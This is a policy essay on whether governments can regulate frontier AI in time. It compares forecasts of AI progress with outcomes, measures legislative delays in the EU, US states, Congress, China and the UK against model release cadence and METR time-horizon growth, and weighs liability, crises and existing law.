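From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were equally accurate.

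On AI, both groups expected too little. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that models actually achieved on three tests:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

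The experts had not ruled these results out, and events given a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. The three questions were also closely related, so one mistake about the general pace of progress could explain all three errors. Still, the superforecasters' general forecasting skill did not help them here, and their errors were larger than the experts'.

The institute has since set up a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In a wave that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked how long METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

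The forecasters would have done better to extend the recent trend. With a doubling time of 131 days, 1.5 hours grows to almost 6 by the end of December. Their medians are close to what the older doubling time of 196 days implies, as if progress had not sped up since 2019.

Forecasts about dangerous abilities have also underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results of a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters. Most of the experts had predicted that AI would not cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. A five-year error is serious for a government that needs several years to pass a law.

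AI's progress in mathematics was another surprise. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In November 2026, a year after the paper appeared, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. If the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the years to 2040, they would have given the first year a chance of about 4%.

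The experts did think success was more likely than not, and a single event cannot show that the 60% estimate was wrong, but they misjudged the timing. By August the mathematician Daniel Litt was already describing "a massive explosion of mathematical outputs" in *The End of Mathematics* (2026).

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonable arguments that a model might reach a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over 2 hours, by METR's estimate at the time. Progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. A government that had prepared for the faster scenario would have been only about half a year early, judging by the estimate for Opus 4.6.

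Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, is among those who shortened their forecasts in 2026. Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include the speed of progress on checkable work such as mathematics, and METR's findings at Anthropic.

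Others expect a longer wait from much the same evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel hosted in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side, put that chance at more than 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027.

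The expert panel was even more cautious in the spring. Its members gave an 80% chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The term roughly means AI that can do nearly all desk work better than most professionals at a reasonable cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. These forecasts describe different events, and some came before the autumn's results, but definitions alone can't explain the gap between 2027 and 2050.

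### How much of "nobody knows" survives

Taken literally, Clifford's remark was too strong even in 2023, when OpenAI had already predicted GPT-4's loss and much of its performance on a programming test. Since then, anyone has been able to use METR's trend to make a rough forecast of the length of software tasks that models will be able to complete a year later. Such a forecast may be off by a factor of several, as Cotra's probably was, but it is much better than having no forecast.

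Clifford's narrower claim to the committee, about specific domains, has held up well. Developers still have no reliable way to predict when a model will succeed at a task that all earlier models failed. In the biological and mathematical cases, experts had foreseen the ability but misjudged the date by years. Step (1) is therefore best read as the claim that nobody can say in advance when a particular dangerous ability will arrive.

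That version is less alarming in one respect, because a government can prepare for an ability that experts have already named, but deciding when to act is still hard. In most of the errors described here, the ability arrived earlier than predicted, so a government that waits until the median expert forecast date is more likely to act too late than too early.

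## How long laws take and how fast AI systems change

People who doubt that governments can keep up with AI usually point out that a law takes years, while a better model comes out every few months. Step (3) of the argument is a version of what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the general claim that technology changes faster than the law. The comparison is fair for most statutes, but the size of the gap depends on which stages of the legal process one counts.

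A law goes through roughly five stages:

- recognition, when officials or legislators notice a problem and decide to act
- drafting, when they turn that decision into a formal proposal
- adoption, when a legislature debates, amends and passes the proposal
- application, when companies have to start obeying the rules
- enforcement, when a regulator can investigate companies and fine them

A government's response time is the time between its decision to act and the date its measure takes effect. This excludes recognizing the problem, which can take years and is hard to date. It may also exclude enforcement, because some laws create duties well before anyone can punish a company for ignoring them.

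### The EU's AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. They published ethics guidelines in April 2019. That July Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become the Commission's president, promised to put forward AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. By that deadline the Commission had published only a white paper, which set out options and invited comments. It proposed the legislation on 21 April 2021, 34 months after appointing the experts.

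The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It imposed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and none on most others. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the proposal.

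GPT-3 had come out ten months before the drafters published their text, so the technology had not simply overtaken them. Some legislators also noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. The member states' governments began adding general-purpose AI to their version in late 2021 and agreed on that version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament added its own duties for these models in June 2023, and negotiators for the two sides reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023.

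Part of the 2021 draft did not need revising. It required companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, and that requirement covered ChatGPT as well as it had covered the less capable customer-service bots of 2021.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. On that day, as the Future of Life Institute (2024) noted in its guide to the law, none of the requirements applied. They have come in by stages since then, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates from entry into force onwards:

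| Date | Event | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes the proposal | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those rules and the bans begins | 63 |
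| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses apply | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 87 |

Older guides give earlier dates for the last two rows because the EU has since delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by 12 months. The original dates, which the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT sets out, were August 2026 and August 2027.

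It did so through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the Parliament and the governments adopted on 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm Cooley says it entered into force on 27 July. Without the Omnibus, the first set of high-risk rules would have applied six days later, so companies spent most of a year preparing for a deadline they expected the EU to move.

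According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, an account of the deal from May, the EU's stated reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the standards and support measures they needed to comply. The Act states many duties in general terms. For instance, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and engineers need a technical standard to know how to test for that. As a result, the longest wait now comes after the Act's entry into force. That took 39 months from the proposal, and another 40 months will pass before the rules apply to the listed high-risk uses.

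Whether the EU looks quick or slow depends on which dates are compared. Negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models about 12 months after ChatGPT came out. Those rules applied after 32 months, and enforcement began after 44. The high-risk rules of December 2027 come nine and a half years after the experts were appointed. The 44 months matter most for Clifford's argument, because he was talking about general-purpose models, and a government that cannot yet enforce its rules is poorly equipped to deal with a company that ignores them.

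### Laws elsewhere

Some other governments have been much faster than the EU, and some much slower. This table measures time from the first formal step, which was a published draft, a bill, a government's promise or a decision to hold talks.

| Measure | First formal step | What happened | Time from first step to application |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | Regulators issued them in July 2023 | 4 months |
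| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | Governor signed it in September 2025 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | Governor signed it in December 2025 | 22 months (due January 2027) |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | Act entered into force in August 2024 | 51 months |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Never applied |
| UK AI bill | July 2024 | No bill by December 2026 | More than 28 months so far |
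| UN rules on autonomous weapons | November 2013 | Governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting | 13 years so far |

China's measures are the clearest exception to the pattern of laws taking years while AI systems change in months. The country's internet regulator published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version took effect on 15 August. These were agency rules rather than a statute, and the regulator called them "interim". China has moved more slowly on a full AI statute. Its cabinet put one on its legislative plan in June 2023, but more than three years later the national economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

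Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether they could cause catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in under seven months, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Wiener introduced a second bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Its main requirements, that developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, were added only in July, after a group of experts appointed by Newsom made its recommendations. Newsom signed it less than three months later. California therefore took about three months, nine months or nearly two years to get a law on frontier models, depending on whether one counts from the July text, the January bill or SB 1047.

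New York's legislators were even faster, passing the RAISE Act, the bill on reporting AI safety incidents, about three months after its introduction. Governor Hochul then took six months to negotiate changes and sign it, and companies do not have to comply until 1 January 2027. Legislative debate therefore accounts for only about a seventh of the 22 months from introduction to compliance, so shortening the steps after the vote would save more time than shortening the debate.

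Britain has not got past the drafting stage. Ministers in 2023 were waiting for evidence before legislating. A new government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, now prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.

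The UN's work on autonomous weapons suggests how long that could take. In November 2013 the members of a convention on conventional weapons decided to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, and in November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Thirteen years is an extreme case for an international agreement, since states are slower to restrict their own weapons than to regulate companies. The Bletchley agreement on testing, which was not binding, took weeks to prepare.

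### One developer's releases in 2026

The estimate that AI systems change within months is based on release dates. Anthropic is a good example because it publishes its launch dates and released several generations of its best model within the year.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 February. Claude Mythos Preview followed in early April, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the next release on 9 June. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit what it will do in areas such as cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. Version 5.1 came out on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November.

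Anthropic replaced its most capable model four times in 277 days, or once every two to three months. SB 53, one of the fastest laws in the table, took almost nine months from introduction to signature. A legislature working at that speed this year could have started a bill with Opus 4.6 in mind and finished it just before Mythos 5.2 appeared.

If smaller and cheaper models are included, and each Fable and Mythos pair is counted once, Anthropic launched 13 models between 5 February and 9 November, or one every 23 days on average. It launched eight of them while the EU was passing the Omnibus. This count exaggerates how fast abilities improved, because many launches made an existing level of ability cheaper. For example, Anthropic described Opus 5 as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price.

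Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much a model has improved. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with its predecessor, which was only 69 days older:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (real freelance projects) | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| RoboDojo Sim (controlling simulated robots) | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to software) | 32.4% | 49.1% |
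| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, graded against a checklist) | 61.5% | 66.1% |

The score on freelance projects more than doubled, while the score on office work rose by less than five points. A legislator who had read only the version numbers would have expected a minor update. Anthropic chose which tests to publish, but it probably did not pick only flattering results, since it included the last two rows.

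A model can take longer to make than the two months between releases, because developers work on several at once. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 after training it. A model can also exist well before its public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group in April and released a model of the same class to everyone in June, so a government that knew about the April model had two months' notice of what the public would get.

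That June release also showed that governments can act faster than they can pass laws. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launching them, and restored it on 1 July. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives.

### How much longer tasks become while a law passes

Release dates show how often models change but not by how much. METR's time horizon allows a rough calculation. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, then over *T* days it grows by a factor of

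2^(*T/D*)

The AI Act took 1,198 days to get from proposal to entry into force. The most recent estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI models can do doubles comes from METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which Newsroom America reports as four months, or about 122 days. At that rate, the length would double 9.8 times while the Act was in progress, so by the end models could do tasks about 900 times as long as at the start.

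This assumes that the trend holds for the whole period, and the result is very sensitive to the doubling time. The other rows below use the three figures that METR published in January:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 1,198 days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 6.1 | about 70 times |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 9.1 | about 570 times |
| 4 months (November 2026 figure) | 9.8 | about 900 times |
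| 89 days (models since 2024) | 13.5 | about 11,000 times |

The uncertainty is large even within one row. METR's plausible range for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of between 170 and 2,300 times.

AI progress during the AI Act's 1,198 days provides a check on the calculation. When the Commission published its proposal, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3, which had a horizon of about nine seconds by METR's original 2025 estimates. GPT-4o, released three months before the Act entered into force, had a horizon of six to nine minutes on the same tasks, depending on the software METR used to run the test. The horizon therefore grew 40 to 60 times, a little less than in the slowest row of the table. The faster rows apply to a law started now, if progress continues at the pace of the last two or three years.

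If a legislature had taken up a bill when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and moved at the AI Act's speed, the law would enter into force in March 2029. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. If that doubled every four months, the best models of March 2029 would have a horizon of about 4,900 hours, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work. On the slowest trend, their horizon would be about nine weeks of work. Legislators could not plan confidently for either outcome, but in both cases the law would apply to models that can finish whole projects rather than tasks that take an afternoon.

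Shorter procedures reduce the problem sharply because the growth is exponential. If task length doubles every four months, it doubles once in the four months that China's measures took. It grows about eightfold in the year between SB 53's introduction and its application, and about 45-fold in the RAISE Act's 22 months. Shortening either of the two longer procedures by eight months would divide the growth during it by four.

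### What releases and benchmarks leave out

A horizon of several months would be far outside what anyone has measured. METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of them, so METR used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR's method ignores, would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Errors of that size hardly matter when the disputed quantity is a factor of 70 or 900, but an error that grew with the length of the task would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning more skilled people to the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data.

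Evaluating AI models also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model and does not evaluate all of them. Its list of time horizons had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when it last reported which models were missing. A government that waited for independent figures would sometimes still be waiting when the developer replaced the model.

The recent acceleration in AI progress may be narrower than the headline trend suggests. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, but it had too little data on earlier kinds of models to be sure.

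In METR's comparison, a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a contractor on the first day. Someone who already knew the software would finish sooner. A model with a two-hour horizon is more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than others. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

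Figures from inside companies are much lower. According to Naam's reconstruction, the METR trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own staff's work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Critics dispute how Naam derived the expected horizon, but even a large correction would leave a wide gap between the length of a test task that a model can finish and the length of a job that an employee can safely hand over to it.

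Slow adoption adds to the delay between a model's release and its effects. A company with access to a new model still has to connect it to its own systems, learn which mistakes it makes and decide who is responsible for them. Effects that depend on thousands of companies doing this, such as large job losses, will lag behind the release, perhaps by years. A law that takes four years could still come in time to address them.

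Attacks don't require such a delay, because one capable user can carry them out. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, someone may exploit that ability within days of getting access. Even China's four-month procedure would then be too slow unless the government had started it before the model's release.

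## Why lawmaking lags, and when governments act quickly

Laws may take years because of how legislatures work, in which case a government can do little about step (3) except start earlier. The delay may instead come from people in charge who would rather wait, and it could then end as soon as they change their minds. The United States is a good place to compare the two explanations because it has most of the leading developers and Congress has passed no law on frontier models.

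### What happens to AI bills in Congress

*Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers the AI-related bills introduced in Congress from 2017 to 2025. Congress passed or voted down only 4.23% of them. The paper links the stalling to committees that never take up the bills they receive, the difficulty of coordinating many sponsors, and gaps in expertise.

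Khan, Rushdi and Akengin give the same percentage in a conference poster, *From Proposals to Enactment*, along with counts for 150 bills introduced up to August 2025. Of these, 89 stalled in committee and 26 received no action after introduction. Congress passed three, none about AI safety, and voted down one. Those four bills are 2.7% of the 150, which does not match the poster's headline figure, though both percentages are low.

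Passage rates are low for other subjects too. The poster gives a rate of 6.25% for all bills, and in a set of 150 the difference between that and 4.23% is three bills. The method also counts a pending bill from 2025 as not passed, although Congress could still pass it until January 2027. Congress also often passes AI provisions inside larger bills. The National AI Initiative Act, for example, became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act.

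The evidence about causes is weaker still. Khan and colleagues tested 12 factors, and only one stood out: bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (p = 0.027). Testing 12 factors gives a good chance of finding one such result by luck, and the usual correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.004.

State legislatures enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate, according to a study of 1,419 state bills by Khan, Akengin and colleagues (*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*). The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 state AI bills signed in 2025, or 21% of active bills. Committees are also the main barrier to a floor vote in the states, so the existence of committees alone cannot explain Congress's lower rate.

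### Delay as a safeguard

Lawmaking lags partly because it is designed to be slow. A US bill normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and then past the president. 41 of the 100 senators can usually block it. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto in *The Federalist* No. 73 (1788) by arguing that preventing bad laws was worth the loss of a few good ones.

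Agencies face similar checks. They must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer serious objections, or a court can strike the rule down. Since 2024, US courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, which makes it riskier for an agency to stretch an old law to cover a new technology.

These steps do catch errors. The EU's long procedure gave legislators time to add the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If they had passed the first draft in six months, they would have had to start again.

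But the same institutions sometimes pass a law in days, so their structure explains why a bill fails unless leaders push it through, but not why leaders decline to push a particular bill.

### The Trahan-Obernolte bill

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. That day House members Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety testing of AI models, according to Parekh's summary of the September New York Times article.

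They published a 269-page draft on 4 June. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as drawn from the June draft.

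By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The majority's leaders decide which bills reach a vote, and some Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee thought a vote was unlikely before 2027, leaving Trahan and Obernolte's bill stalled five months after they drafted it.

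That chairman, Brett Guthrie, had already said that the country must "win the battle against China" and would become uncompetitive if it regulated the way Europe or California does, in remarks quoted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. President Trump has made the same argument. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, blames the administration for the delay, noting that it reversed Biden's executive order and earlier progress on testing. In the Senate, Ted Cruz's package of AI bills was awaiting White House approval in the summer, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

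The dispute over state laws is harder to get around because each side wants something from the other. An executive order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that such laws generally stand unless Congress overrides them. Opponents of California's and New York's rules therefore need a federal statute, while supporters would rather have no federal statute than a weak one that replaces those rules.

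Lobbying is also part of the political explanation, although its effect is hard to measure. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, cites a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. It also says that France and Germany successfully pushed to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. But companies don't all lobby in the same direction. By October 2026 the heads of the main developers were calling for regulation (Baird, 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*), and Congress still had not acted.

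In November the obstacle was partly a fight over which committees would lead. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, makes the stronger claim that these fights, rather than policy, are blocking a law. But Democrats rejected the draft in June because of what it would do, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

On this evidence, the delay in Washington is mostly a political choice, and the structure of Congress makes that choice easy because leaders can stop a bill by doing nothing. Calling the delay a lag also assumes that Congress should have passed something. If Guthrie is right that regulation would give China the lead, Congress made a decision by not advancing the bill, and the dispute is over whether that decision was good.

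### What fast measures have in common

Legislatures can move in days when leaders of the main parties agree on a measure. Each date range below runs from the first formal proposal to the day the measure became law.

| Statute | First formal proposal | Became law | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 days |
| US CARES Act (pandemic aid) | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 days |
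| US Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (bank rescue) | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 days |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (intimate images) | 18 June 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 11 months |

The bank rescue came after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The House voted the bill down on 29 September, the main US share index fell by 7% the same day, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Lawmakers had learned little more about banking by then, but they had seen the harm of rejecting the bill.

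These emergency statutes mostly gave money and powers to organisations that already existed, such as finance ministries and health services. That is much quicker than designing a new system of supervision. Congress took until July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's failure, to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which changed how banks are regulated. Britain passed its Coronavirus Act quickly partly because officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic years earlier.

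The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated fakes. It is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House did not vote before that Congress ended, so its sponsors reintroduced it in January. No emergency forced Congress to act, but the victims were identifiable, the harm was easy to understand and hardly anyone defended it. Rules for frontier models have none of those advantages. Shortly before the midterm elections, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, which voters see on their bills.

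Agencies that already hold the necessary powers can also act quickly. On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department could move quickly because Congress had given it broad powers over exports in 2018, and because an interim final rule takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. Even so, the rule came four years after the first controls on such chips. Delegated powers shorten the time from a decision to its effect, but officials still have to notice a gap in the rules and agree to close it.

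The Trump administration considered AI legislation a threat to competitiveness, but it acted quickly on AI when it saw a threat to security. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and national security on 2 June 2026, and by the end of July his administration had set up the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order called for, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

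### Whether global rules need a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. The United States has little reason to restrain its own companies through a treaty, they say, and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential model weights. A crisis changes these incentives because inaction then harms everyone at once. It also concentrates authority for a while, so people who would normally block an agreement can't.

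Governments acted quickly after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. By that September, they had adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. They were able to negotiate it at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed.

Their other cases show how easily this can fail. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little new international governance followed, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people, and countries still mostly acted separately. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting treaties and giving national AI safety institutes emergency roles before a crisis.

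A crisis may not be necessary either. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientific evidence prompted them to act, including the discovery two years earlier of a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The comparison with AI is only partly encouraging, because that evidence was much easier to check than a forecast of what the next AI model will do, and only a few companies made the chemicals.

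Rules made in a crisis are also often poor. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises do not reliably produce good governance, and note that poorer countries had little say in the banking rules that followed 2008. Britain's Coronavirus Act gave the police powers over people who might be infectious, and prosecutors who reviewed the early charges under those powers found that every one was wrongful. The US Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, then decided within two weeks of the law passing to buy shares in banks instead. It could do that only because Congress had worded the law broadly, which is a risk if officials use the freedom badly.

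Baird proposes a middle course, a commission of legislators, companies and independent experts that would first report within six months. It would be modelled on the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, 45 days after those attacks, but did not reorganise the intelligence agencies until December 2004, after that commission had reported. Six months is quick by comparison, but if METR's four-month doubling time holds, the length of tasks that models can complete would almost triple in that time.

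### Whether existing law is enough

Some people doubt that the delay matters much, because AI companies already have to obey laws on fraud, negligence, dangerous products and computer crime. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents on AI, including bills that never passed. Finance and healthcare received relatively little attention in these documents, although experts rated both as highly vulnerable to AI risks. But banks and hospitals were heavily regulated before AI, and Hung and colleagues warn that the low attention does not prove a gap, because general laws and industry-specific rules may cover the same risks.

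Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has long objected to the idea that technology outruns law as if the two were in a race. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses argues that most laws cope with most new technologies, and that the exceptions fall into four different problems. With examples from AI, they are:

- New conduct may need a rule of its own, such as a duty to report a large training run.
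- It may be unclear how an old rule applies, as when a court has to decide whether a chatbot is a "product".
- A rule may cover too much or too little, like the first draft of the AI Act, which classified systems by their intended purpose.
- A rule may lose its point. Letting bank customers identify themselves by voice makes little sense once software can copy voices.

Faster legislation would not solve all four problems. Courts can decide what counts as a product without a new statute, but they cannot create a reporting system for training runs. The claim in (3) is strongest for the first kind of problem, which includes most of the dangers Clifford described to the committee.

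Recent state lawsuits against OpenAI test how far existing law applies to AI. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. In 2024 *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, a paper on US AI regulation, said that court cases had not yet changed AI law much but could become important if Congress stayed deadlocked. That prediction now looks good, but the courts are no faster than lawmaking. The eight states sued more than 46 months after ChatGPT came out, when the EU could already enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and a judgment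 may take years more.

Liability can still prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand the risks better than regulators do. This is true of frontier AI. But liability works badly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

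Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $5 billion removing the risk, although everyone else would gain if it did. The victims of a cyberattack may also never learn which model the attacker used.

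A court can order a company to stop before anyone is hurt. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, relying on California's laws against unfair business practices, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their evidence includes warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. But judges usually want proof that a particular harm is likely and imminent before they order a halt, and the plaintiffs will struggle to provide that proof if nobody can say when a dangerous ability will arrive.

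## What governments need in order to act, and what they have

Step (4) of the argument, that governments lack adequate means of mitigating the harm, is hard to judge as long as "equipped" stays a single word. A government that can deal with a dangerous model needs six separate abilities:

- getting information from developers, including about models they have not released
- understanding that information, which takes people who can run evaluations and interpret the results
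- deciding with legal authority, so that a decision binds companies that disagree with it
- acting in time to prevent the harm, or at least to limit it
- enforcing, which means finding out about violations and making them costly
- coordinating across borders, because most countries have no leading developer but people everywhere can use the models

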